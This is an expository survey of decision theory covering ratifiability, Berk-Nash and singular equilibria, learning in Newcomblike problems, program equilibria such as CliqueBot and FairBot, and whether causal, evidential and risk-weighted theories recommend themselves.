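An agent can also reach something like equilibrium by learning from experience, without predicting her own choices. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo 2014) considers people who may have a mistaken picture of their environment. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each person's strategy is a best reply to her beliefs, and of the beliefs she considers possible, she holds those that best fit the results of the strategies in use. Nash equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium are special cases in which the beliefs she considers possible include the correct one. In a self-confirming equilibrium, beliefs may still be wrong about things the players' strategies never reveal.

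Like a ratifiable act, an equilibrium decision is best given the beliefs that go with making it, but those beliefs depend on the decision for a different reason. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence of something already settled, whereas here the decision causes the data the agent learns from. She may then keep making a poor decision because she never sees the data that would count against it.

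*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) describes an agent who settles on a losing default in this way. She makes one decision on each of several projects, and her output falls as her decisions get further from the right ones. She is uncertain what the right decisions are and how much mistakes reduce her output. She is also certain that her ability is lower than it is. She can choose a default that takes no effort, but then she sees only her output. If she makes other decisions, she also sees how small changes to them would affect her output.

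Suppose an agent can produce 10 by making the right decisions, which takes effort worth 0.25, or 9.25 by choosing the default. She loses 0.5 by choosing the default, but she believes that someone of her ability can produce at most 9. When the default gives her 9.25, the best explanation available to her is that she loses nothing by choosing it, either because the default is right or because mistakes don't matter. Under both explanations, effort spent on anything else would be wasted, so the default is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

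The right decisions are also a Berk-Nash equilibrium. She produces 10, again more than she thought possible, and sees that no small change would help. This could mean that all her decisions are right or that mistakes do no harm. The data fit both explanations equally well, and if she is confident enough in the first, she will keep making the effort.

Jin works out which explanation she will come to believe. As data accumulate, her beliefs concentrate around the explanation that has more nearby alternatives that fit almost as well. The first explanation, "Mistakes don't matter", requires one quantity to be exactly zero. The second, "All my decisions are right", requires a separate coincidence for each decision. After *t* observations, the weight on the first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, and the weight on the second roughly in proportion to 1/*t* raised to half the number of decisions.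 With three decisions, the odds of the first against the second grow roughly as the square root of *t*, so she concludes that mistakes don't matter, returns to the default and stays there. With one decision she comes to believe the second explanation, and with two neither becomes decisively more likely, so in both cases she can continue to make the right decisions.

Jin calls a decision a "singular equilibrium" if it is a best reply to the explanations this process favours. With three or more decisions, the default is the only singular equilibrium. It is both stable and bad for the agent because once she stops making an effort, she no longer gets the information that might change her mind.

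Some problems have no singular equilibrium, and the agent may then keep switching between options. In another of Jin's examples, a scientist with an unsuccessful career can stay in her job or become a manager. While she stays, she comes to believe that she has no scientific ability, although in fact she has ability and bad circumstances cancel it out. She also believes that scientific ability makes people worse managers, so management looks attractive. Once she is a manager, she learns from her results how much scientific ability she has, and moving back looks better. But in her old job, her data again favour the simpler explanation that she has no ability, and she leaves once more. Like the man deciding between Damascus and Aleppo, she finds that each option gives her a reason to prefer the other. She can go through this cycle even though the true explanation is among those she considers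 and she discovers it every time she becomes a manager.

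## When does a program endorse its own execution?

An agent who runs a program has settled many choices in advance, and a predictor who knows the program can respond to those choices before she makes any of them. Jeffrey's test, in which the agent supposes that she has decided on an act, can be adapted to programs. She supposes that a particular program is running and that the environment has already responded to it, then asks whether the program's acts are the best available. A program that passes this test by its own standard is self-ratifying. This term is not established, and the idea draws on philosophy, game theory and the theory of agents with limited time and memory.

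### Ratifiable and optimal policies

If a predictor's behavior depends only on what a program does, and not on how the program computes it, the environment responds to the program's policy. Let U(A|π) be the value of act A when the probabilities of the states are conditional on the program using policy π. The policy π is *ratifiable* if U(A|π) ≥ U(B|π) for every act A that it may take and every alternative B. If the policy covers several situations, this must hold in each of them.

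The value of the policy itself is the average value of its acts, weighted by how likely it is to take them:

V(π) = π(A₁) × U(A₁|π) + π(A₂) × U(A₂|π) + …

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher V(π). The agent tests whether π is ratifiable by varying the act while keeping the environment's response to π fixed. When she looks for an optimal policy, she instead lets the environment respond to each policy she considers.

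These two comparisons give opposite results in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor reads the agent's program before filling the opaque box and is right with probability 0.99, the figures are the same as for the single acts.

| Program | What it earns | What the other act would earn, given the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Always take both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 |

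The two-boxing program is ratifiable, but the one-boxing program earns 90 times as much and isn't ratifiable. In other problems, the optimal policy is also ratifiable. For example, if Death knows how likely the man is to go to each city but not where he will end up, tossing a fair coin is the optimal policy and the only ratifiable one.

### Judging the program or the act

Causal theorists think the ratifiability test makes the right comparison, because the program's act comes too late to affect the prediction. They can still recommend installing the one-boxing program beforehand, since that influences what the predictor does.

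*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) defends the opposite view, using functional decision theory. It treats an agent as running a decision algorithm that other people or machines may also run. If a predictor is accurate because he runs a close copy of the agent's algorithm, then the prediction and the act are both outputs of the same function. The agent should therefore compare what would happen if that function returned "one box" with what would happen if it returned "two boxes", rather than imagine a change in her action alone. If it returned "one box", the opaque box would almost certainly be full, so she takes one box.

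Functional decision theory still recommends acts, and Soares and Levinstein say explicitly that it does not tell an agent which algorithm to have. It therefore directly disagrees with causal decision theory about whether to take one box or both. A program can endorse one-boxing if it judges itself as functional decision theory does, but if it judges itself by U, given that it is running, it can endorse only two-boxing.

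This theory differs from evidential decision theory, and the two disagree about a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. She receives the letter. Evidential decision theory favours paying, because, given the letter, paying implies that there are no termites and refusing implies that there are, so V(pay) is −1,000 and V(refuse) is −1,000,000.

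But a program that pays never prevents damage. It receives the letter only when there are no termites, and then loses $1,000. A program that refuses receives the letter only when there are termites, and loses nothing beyond the damage. Refusing is therefore the optimal policy. It is also ratifiable, because a homeowner whose program refuses knows on receiving the letter that she has termites, and paying would only add to her losses. She should refuse according to both functional and causal decision theory. The example shows that an agent can maximise V at every choice and still follow a policy with a lower V than another available policy.

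Soares and Levinstein base their case against causal decision theory on problems like Death on Olympus. Death will look for the agent where he has predicted she will be, and he can foresee the result of any mental coin toss she might use to decide. She values escaping him at 1,000. She can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb is worth -1,001 to her, but if she dies there she gets a conversation with the gods worth 1,501.

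| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Each city dominates Olympus, so a causal theorist goes to one of them, meets Death and gets 0. An agent who follows functional decision theory climbs Olympus, meets Death and gets 500. Soares and Levinstein think the second agent has plainly done better. A causal theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that this agent would have got 1,000 in either city, because Death was waiting on Olympus.

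Functional decision theory also needs an account of what would happen if a function's output on a given input were different, which nobody has yet worked out. That output is a mathematical fact, so its being different is impossible. The theory also needs a measure of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to vary together. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge both gaps but think the right answers are clear in the cases they discuss. That is doubtful for Egan's case of a button that kills all psychopaths. On one reading, being a psychopath consists partly in being disposed to press such buttons, so the agent's algorithm settles whether she is one. On another, psychopathy is a condition that influences the algorithm. Soares and Levinstein prefer the first reading but allow that there are others, and an agent must choose one before she can apply the theory.

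A causal theorist may be able to reach the optimal policy without such impossible suppositions. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies problems in which parts of the environment, called dependants, follow policies that depend on the agent's own. Some dependants may be exact copies of her. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs such a copy, and that the agent can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. She gives each a probability of one half, and either way she wants the original to get as much money as possible. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the original, it costs $1,000. Taking one box therefore has the higher U by (0.5 × 1,000,000) − (0.5 × 1,000) = 499,500. This reasoning would not apply to an agent who knew that the predictor had only studied her past behaviour.

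### What a learner can settle on

An agent might apply neither test and simply learn from rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, worked out which policies such an agent can end up with. They consider situations like that of a self-driving car. If the car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are and treat it the same every day, so caution seems to prevent accidents without adding much travel time. If the car is known to be cautious every day, other drivers cut in front of it, and its journeys take much longer. The result of a cautious manoeuvre therefore depends on both the manoeuvre and the car's policy.

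Bell and colleagues call a problem of this kind a Newcomblike decision process. It has a set of situations and a set of acts, and the rewards and the changes from one situation to the next may depend on both the agent's act and its policy. They study value-based learners, which use experience to update their estimates of how much reward each act brings in each situation, and mostly take the act with the highest estimate.

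In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability p of taking one box, and he fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box always adds 5. This gives:

U(one box | π) = 10p

U(two boxes | π) = 10p + 5

V(π) = 5 + 5p

The optimal policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But a learner that usually takes one box and occasionally tries two gets 5 more whenever it does. It raises its estimate for two boxes and takes both more often, so the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The learner ends up earning 5.

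The paper's main theorem generalises this. It assumes that in the long run the learner takes only acts with the highest estimates, and that if its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner settles on is ratifiable in the situations it keeps encountering. If the policy were not ratifiable there, some other act would be better than one it takes, the learner's estimates would reflect this, and the learner would abandon the policy. Bell and colleagues show that for several standard learning rules, the estimates become accurate if the learner keeps trying every act and the environment responds continuously to its policy.

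This can greatly reduce a learner's reward. In another of their examples, a policy chooses between two acts, taking the first with probability p. The first act earns 1 − 100(p − ½)² and the second earns 1 less. The optimal policy takes the first act with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But the first act is better whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which earns −24.

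These results depend on what the predictor can foresee. If he predicts each act separately, including exploratory ones, the reward depends only on the act, so the problem is an ordinary one and the learner discovers that one-boxing earns more. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI systems, whose choices can look random from outside even though anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities.

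Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists if the environment responds continuously, meaning that a small change in the policy's probabilities produces only a small change in the response. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, as Halpern's does for mixed acts. The condition fails in Halpern's example, where the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever the agent randomises at all. They argue that continuity is often realistic, because an observer who estimates a policy from a sample of its behaviour will respond similarly to similar policies.

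A decision problem can have several ratifiable policies. Suppose a learner plays a game with an opponent who draws his acts from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. In any symmetric game with such an opponent, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it.

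Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may never reach it. One common design takes the act with the highest estimated value, except for occasional experiments that become rarer over time. In Death in Damascus, it can't settle on the even mixture because it always strongly favours one city. Another design gives every act some probability and increasingly favours those with higher estimates. In simulations of a version of Death in Damascus with unequal payoffs, this learner usually found the right mixture, provided that its preference for the better-looking act grew slowly enough. But in one three-act problem, it almost certainly never settles. The only ratifiable policy there is an even mixture, and near that mixture each round of learning pushes the policy further away.

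A simpler problem seems to have the same effect. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies its probabilities, and the learner values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −10. Always playing rock would produce only draws, but paper would then win, so that policy isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to play each sign with equal probability, which earns −3 on average. In simulations the learners kept switching between the three signs, although Bell and colleagues could not prove that this would continue forever.

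A learner that never settles on a policy may still take each act a stable share of the time. Bell and colleagues show that, in problems with a single situation, if the learner puts nearly all its probability on whichever act currently looks best, then the acts it keeps taking a positive share of the time must all be equally good when taken with certainty. Both cities in Death in Damascus meet this condition, because a man who always goes to the same city always dies, whichever city it is.

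Learners that stop experimenting are less constrained, because they can settle on any policy whose acts all earn the same, even if an act they never take would earn more. Such a learner might keep taking one box because it no longer tests what taking two would earn. A more direct remedy is to learn the values of whole policies instead of acts. Bell and colleagues note earlier findings that learners of this kind choose as evidential theorists do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes the convergence theorem as a reason to evaluate policies directly. For simple Newcomb-like problems, it builds an agent that plans by the lowest expected reward compatible with its uncertainty.

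### An agent who knows her own program

An evidential agent who knows enough about her own program will choose between acts as a causal theorist does, even though evidential theorists might be expected to side with the one-boxing program. The argument that she will choose this way is a stronger version of the tickle defence.

Suppose that the agent settles on a mixed act and that a chance device then selects one of the simple acts. Each simple act has at least a small probability, so V is defined for all of them. She also knows which mixture she has settled on. Her act can then tell her only how the chance device turned out, and this is no evidence about anything that happened earlier. So for every state S that her act doesn't influence:

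P(S | A and mixture) = P(S | mixture)

Once she knows the mixture, V and U are equal for every act, so an evidential theorist will accept the same mixtures as a causal one. For example, suppose she takes one box 99% of the time and the predictor knows this. Given her mixture, the million is equally probable whether she takes one box or both. V is therefore 1,000 higher for two-boxing, and she will shift as much probability to it as she can. For the same reason, she confesses in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin who runs the same program but has a separate chance device.

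The argument requires that nothing else links her act to the state, and in particular that no predictor can foresee the result of the chance device. If Death can foresee it, an evidential agent sees no point in paying to randomise or flee, while a causal agent may still flee half the time in the hope of surviving. The theories also still differ on Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees every act perfectly.

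The agent doesn't need to know her mixture exactly. If she is only slightly uncertain about it, and the state doesn't depend abruptly on it, her act is only slight evidence about the state, so V and U are close. She doesn't need a chance device either, because her own indecision can serve as the mixture, as it did for the man in Damascus.

A more serious objection is that the argument assumes the agent's decision must be ratifiable without showing that it should be. In the argument, she compares acts after she already knows her mixture. If she instead compared whole mixtures by V, she would choose to take one box. A defender can correctly answer that an agent who is certain of her mixture gives all the others a probability of zero, so their V is undefined. But she could have compared the mixtures before she was certain.

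Causal theorists are in a weak position to reject the demand for self-knowledge, because Joyce relied on something similar to deal with Murder Lesion. They can still say, as David Lewis did, that a decision theory should also guide people who don't know themselves so well.

### Agents that predict themselves

In most theories of learning, an agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that have beliefs about whole universes, including their own behaviour, and so predict their own acts together with everyone else's. If such an agent thinks another is similar to it, it will treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, so two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma can both stay silent.

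The paper defines a *subjective embedded equilibrium* for such agents, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself, and those beliefs match what actually happens. In repeated games, the agents come close to such an equilibrium if their initial beliefs satisfy a "grain of truth" condition, meaning that each gives positive probability to the universe they are really in. Under the corresponding condition, agents who assume that their acts are independent of the others' come close to a Nash equilibrium instead.

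This form of self-endorsement is weaker than it may seem. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) emphasises that the agents' beliefs need to be accurate only about histories that can occur when they follow their policies. Suppose two copies always stay silent because each expects that, if it confessed, the other would confess too. Since neither confesses, neither finds out whether this is true. Two copies that always confess are also in equilibrium if each believes the other would confess whatever it did itself. Learners that keep experimenting would test such beliefs.

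The grain of truth condition is hard to meet. Suppose Ann considers a set of policies that Bob might follow, and works out her best policy on that basis. Bob may not have considered her policy, and if he adds it to his own set, his best policy may change to one that Ann has not considered. If she then adds that one, hers may change again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids this problem by constructing a predictor that can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor.

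*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) argues that a solution to this problem can be compatible with earlier proofs that players cannot learn to predict each other, because its result covers only a countable set of policies, each with a positive starting probability. One of the earlier proofs adds a small random number from a continuous range to the players' rewards, and shows that they fail to learn to predict each other for almost every such number. The paper's guarantee therefore holds for agents who already take each other's kind of reasoning into account.

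Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, had found a limit of this sort for players who know each other's algorithms exactly. Two such players can both be rational if they are restricted to a suitable set of solvable games and to opponents who also use rational algorithms, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rationality is also possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but each set requires its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

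Matching pennies illustrates the difficulty. If Ann's algorithm must choose heads or tails and Bob's can calculate its choice, Bob's can choose the opposite. If Ann's can also calculate Bob's choice, each calculation depends on the other's result. At least one calculation must fail to finish or give an answer that is not a best reply. Whether a program can endorse what it does may therefore depend on which other programs it plays against.

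### Programs that read each other

In some games, players gain by letting their programs read each other. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and produces an act, and the players get the payoffs for those acts. Every program has to finish running against every other. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program, so it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

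In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program called CliqueBot stays silent if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise confesses. If both prisoners submit CliqueBot, both stay silent and each serves one year. A prisoner who submitted anything else would cause the other's CliqueBot to confess, and she would serve at least five years. Both submitting CliqueBot is therefore a program equilibrium. Both submitting a program that always confesses is also a program equilibrium, because any equilibrium of the original game in which each player chooses a definite act remains one when players submit programs.

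This doesn't contradict the earlier result that confessing is the only ratifiable act in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prisoner who changes her program changes what the other program does, so the other prisoner's act is no longer a state independent of her choice, and even a causal theorist can recommend submitting CliqueBot. But if she could override her program after the other one had read it, the other prisoner would stay silent and she could confess and go free instead of serving a year. CliqueBot is optimal against itself, but it isn't ratifiable once the other program has responded to it. The arrangement works only because the players can't override their programs after submitting them.

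CliqueBot is also fragile, because it confesses if the other program's code differs from its own by a single space, even if the two programs always do the same thing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that Tennenholtz used such comparisons to prove that a wide range of outcomes can be program equilibria. It also describes programs that instead look at what the opponent will do. One of them, FairBot, stays silent if it can prove that the other program will stay silent, and otherwise confesses.

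Two FairBots both stay silent when they meet, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why. Let P be the statement that FairBot stays silent against FairBot. If there were a proof of P, FairBot would find it and stay silent, so P would be true. The proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement itself. So there is a proof of P, and both programs find it and stay silent.

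A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Duclaux and colleagues discuss DupocBot, which searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies playing each other still stay silent if the limit is large enough. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never stays silent while its opponent confesses. A prisoner who faces it therefore serves at least a year, and she serves exactly a year if she submits DupocBot herself.

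Programs can also run each other instead of searching for proofs. If each always simulated the other, neither would ever finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a program that avoids this by staying silent, without running a simulation, with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually stays silent without simulating further, and every program above it copies that result. With ε at 0.05, a prisoner who always confesses against this program expects to serve 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 years, so she would do better to submit the same program. With three players, each simulation runs two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit unless ε is large.

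Players may choose programs that fail to work together even when each program can read the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people's programs arrange a meeting. If both programs name slot 1, the payoffs are 3 and 1. If both name slot 2, they are 1 and 3, and if both name slot 3, they are 1 and 1. If the programs name different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person may believe that the other has probably submitted a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way if the other program insists. The best reply to such a program is one that insists. If both people reason this way, the meeting doesn't take place, because each chose the best program given a mistaken belief about the other's.

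DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest programs that can renegotiate. Each program first computes the result of both players using their default programs. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep to their defaults. Here the programs might replace any failure to agree with slot 3, so that each person gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, whatever default a player prefers, she will want to submit some program of this kind if she would rather renegotiate when she has nothing to lose by it and is certain that the other program won't punish her willingness to renegotiate.

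## Would a decision theory choose itself?

The players in a program game choose their programs before any program runs. An agent needs a decision theory to make such a choice, and her options may themselves include decision theories. A theory is *self-recommending* if an agent who uses it to choose among decision theories may choose that same theory, and *self-undermining* if she may not. Ratifiability is a different test, of whether the acts of a program that is already running are best by the program's own standard.

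A theory can pass either test and fail the other. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would install a program that takes one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her, so causal decision theory does not recommend itself in this case. Yet an agent who runs causal decision theory will approve of taking both boxes, because that choice is ratifiable.

Death in Damascus gives the opposite result if the man cannot randomise. Before Death makes his prediction, the man compares the programs he could run. Death is equally likely to find him whichever he runs, so causal decision theory is as good as any other and he may choose it. But he must then go to one city or the other, and neither act is ratifiable.

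### Immodest methods

The idea of self-recommendation comes from work on inductive reasoning. In 1971 David Lewis considered methods that use evidence to estimate unknown quantities, such as how often a coin will land heads. One can also use such a method to estimate its own accuracy and that of other methods. Lewis called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He thought nobody could fully trust a method that failed this test, and compared it to a consumer magazine that advises its readers to buy a different one.

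Whether a method is immodest depends on the measure of accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3. She announces a number, q, and receives a penalty based on its distance from the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the penalty is the square of the distance, her expected penalty is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is smallest when q is 0.3. If the penalty is the distance itself, her expected penalty is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest when q is 0, so she expects to do better by announcing 0 than by announcing what she believes.

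### Expected utility theory and its rivals

The natural way to measure a decision theory is by how much utility an agent gets from using it. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) imagines an agent who has to pick a theory before she knows which decision she will face. She assigns probabilities to the possible decisions and to the states of the world, and treats the decisions as independent of the states. A theory's utility is the utility of the option it would lead her to choose.

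Expected utility theory passes this test. It selects an option with the highest expected utility in each decision the agent might face, so no other theory can do better in any single decision or on average. For example, suppose someone will offer her a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price between 0 and 1, with every price equally likely. If she gives rain a probability of p, buying whenever the price is below x has an expected utility of px − x²/2. This is highest when x equals p, which is the cutoff under expected utility theory. Pettigrew's proof covers Savage's version of the theory, in which states are independent of options. He leaves the causal and evidential versions for later work.

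Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the worst utility an option could give her and adds the gain from each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility if R(p) = p, but an agent with R(p) = p² is cautious. She would still accept a bet on a fair coin that wins 4 or loses 1, because it is worth −1 + 5 × R(0.5) = 0.25 to her.

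Now suppose there is only an even chance that anyone will offer her the bet, and she has to settle on a rule in advance. If her rule is to accept, she has a 1/4 chance of losing 1, a 1/2 chance of getting 0 and a 1/4 chance of winning 4. The rule is worth:

−1 + 1 × R(0.75) + 4 × R(0.25) = −1 + 0.5625 + 0.25 = −0.1875

A rule of refusing the bet is worth 0, so she should adopt such a rule, although her theory requires her to accept the bet if someone offers it. The more cautious version of the theory with R(p) = p³ is one such rule, since the bet is worth −0.375 under it.

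Pettigrew finds similar conflicts across a much wider range of decisions. If every two-option, two-state decision is equally likely and one of the states has probability 0.3, an agent with R(p) = p² prefers a somewhat less cautious version of the theory. For some ranges of betting prices, she prefers a more cautious one. Pettigrew has not proved that every risk function except R(p) = p fails, but all the other powers of p he tested, with exponents between 0.5 and 2, failed.

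He gets similar results for agents whose evidence does not support a single probability. Suppose an agent thinks only that the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. One popular rule permits her to choose any option that has the highest expected utility according to some probability in this range. She then has to buy the bet on rain at prices below 0.3 and refuse it above 0.7, but she may do either in between. If she tosses a coin for prices in between, she will sometimes pay 0.69 and sometimes refuse to pay 0.31. She would expect to do better by 0.02, according to every probability in her range, if she bought whenever the price was below 0.5.

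Pettigrew examines six rules for such agents, and only the one that uses the midpoint of the range always recommends itself. An agent who follows it behaves exactly as if she had a precise probability, so the rule offers little to anyone who wanted an alternative to precise probabilities.

A poor theory can also pass the test of choosing itself. Maximin tells an agent to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Whichever theory she uses, she might face a decision in which every option could lead to the worst possible outcome, so maximin ranks all theories equally and permits choosing itself. A theory that permits every option also permits its own use. Pettigrew therefore uses the test only to rule theories out.

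### Does a correct theory have to recommend itself?

Philosophers often criticise a decision theory by describing a series of choices in which following it is certain to leave an agent worse off than she could have been. Maximin, for example, tells her to take 1 for sure rather than a bet that pays 3 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and then to take 1 rather than a bet that pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise. She ends up with 2, when the two bets together would have given her 3 whatever the weather. Pettigrew thinks examples like this prove little, because a theory might make up for such losses in other decisions. Weighing the losses against the gains requires a decision theory, and he argues that only the theory under examination can do this without begging the question.

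Pettigrew also argues more directly that a self-undermining theory cannot be correct. If it were, all its verdicts would be true, including the verdict that the agent may not use it. But it cannot be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all true. He assumes that the agent always manages to choose an option that the theory permits, which sets aside the objection that a correct theory could be too complicated to use.

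A defender of a self-undermining theory can distinguish the question of which acts are rational from the question of which theory is most beneficial to adopt. If an eccentric billionaire offered a fortune to anyone who made every decision by horoscope for a year, accepting might well be rational under the correct theory, but horoscopes would still not be a good guide to what is rational. Meacham (2009) describes less fanciful cases in *Binding and Its Consequences*. An agent who knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it, would do better with a rule of always betting on heads than with a good theory that relies on her later beliefs. An agent who expects her values to change would likewise do better without a good theory, because following one would mean acting on her later values rather than her current ones.

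Pettigrew's version of the test excludes all these cases, because nobody rewards the agent for using a particular theory and her beliefs and values stay the same. So Buchak's defender needs a different answer. She could say that accepting a bet on the spot is a different gamble from adopting a rule of accepting it, because the rule also covers the case in which nobody offers the bet. It may then be rational to reject the rule today and accept the bet tomorrow. This is consistent, but it implies that the agent with R(p) = p² would pay 0.1 today to stop herself from accepting a bet that she thinks it will be rational to accept, since a certain loss of 0.1 is better than a rule worth −0.1875.

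The dispute also depends on which decisions the agent expects to face. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek conclude that theories that accommodate risk undermine themselves when the agent is uncertain in some ways about her future decisions. An agent who was sure she would be offered the bet would have no conflict, because the rule and the act would then be the same gamble.

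### What would a causal theorist install?

Causal decision theory can recommend replacing itself even if the agent knows exactly which decisions she will face. Suppose a causal theorist can replace her own program at noon and will play Newcomb's problem twice that evening. The first predictor examined her in the morning, and the second will examine her in the afternoon. Nothing she does at noon can affect the first prediction, so she wants a program that takes both of the first predictor's boxes. But her new program will affect the second prediction, so she wants it to take only one of the second predictor's boxes.

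By evening, both predictors have filled their boxes, and taking both boxes has the higher U each time. The program she installed at noon will still take one box from the second predictor, so it does not follow causal decision theory. It does not follow evidential decision theory either, since taking one box has the higher V with both predictors. The program treats two otherwise identical problems differently because of when the predictors got their information.

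Causal theorists can accept this result, since they already distinguish the program worth installing from the act worth choosing. But *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats a theory that recommends switching to another theory as in a sense inconsistent, and causal decision theory fails this test because of Newcomb's problem. The objection is strongest if one expects a theory of rational choice to tell an agent what kind of agent to be, whereas causal theorists usually expect it only to tell her what to do.

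Evidential decision theory can undermine itself too. In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Meacham takes from Gibbard and Harper, both boxes are transparent. An evidential theorist can see what is in them before she chooses, so she takes both. The predictor foresees this, and she usually gets only $1,000. An agent who always takes one box, whatever she sees, usually gets $1,000,000. Before the prediction, V is therefore higher for that rule than for evidential decision theory.

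Meacham also discusses a baseball example from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox, and the agent bets on every game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the Yankees are expected to win nine of ten games against the Red Sox, and before each bet an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential theorist bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor says, because she would then win 2 rather than 1, or lose 1 rather than 2. She can expect to lose 7 over the ten games. A causal theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain 7. Without the predictor's announcements, the evidential theorist would also have bet on the Yankees.

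Causal decision theory can also fail without a predictor. Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, first a half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, each more quickly than the last. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of that. But if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which she values at −10. Taking any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many of the others, so she is always better off taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had followed a rule of stopping after the first hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

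### Meacham on binding

None of these agents would have a problem if she could bind herself, that is, irrevocably commit to a future course of action. Before she saw the contents, the evidential theorist would commit to taking one box, and before she heard the predictor, she would commit to betting on the Yankees. Eve would commit to taking a finite number of pieces. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that such cases show how useful binding is, not that anything is wrong with standard decision theory. Meacham's Binding Principle states the general claim that if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against it.

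If the principle is right, both the causal and the evidential theory recommend themselves in the relevant cases. A longer version of Death in Damascus would also not count against causal decision theory. The man is in the desert, an hour from either city, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Each time he starts towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there and turns back. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, and then goes to whichever city is closer. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city at the start and rest for the extra hours.

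However, the principle would help evidential decision theory more than causal decision theory. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made his prediction before the agent was born. Binding cannot change that prediction, so a causal theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. The complaint that causal theorists end up poorer would therefore still apply, while the similar complaints against evidential theorists would not.

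Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision. Giving good advice to someone who can bind herself does not excuse a theory for giving bad advice to someone who cannot. He makes the same objection to excusing a theory because its problems disappear when the agent can randomise. He points out that omniscience would be useful too, but a theory still has to advise people who are not omniscient.

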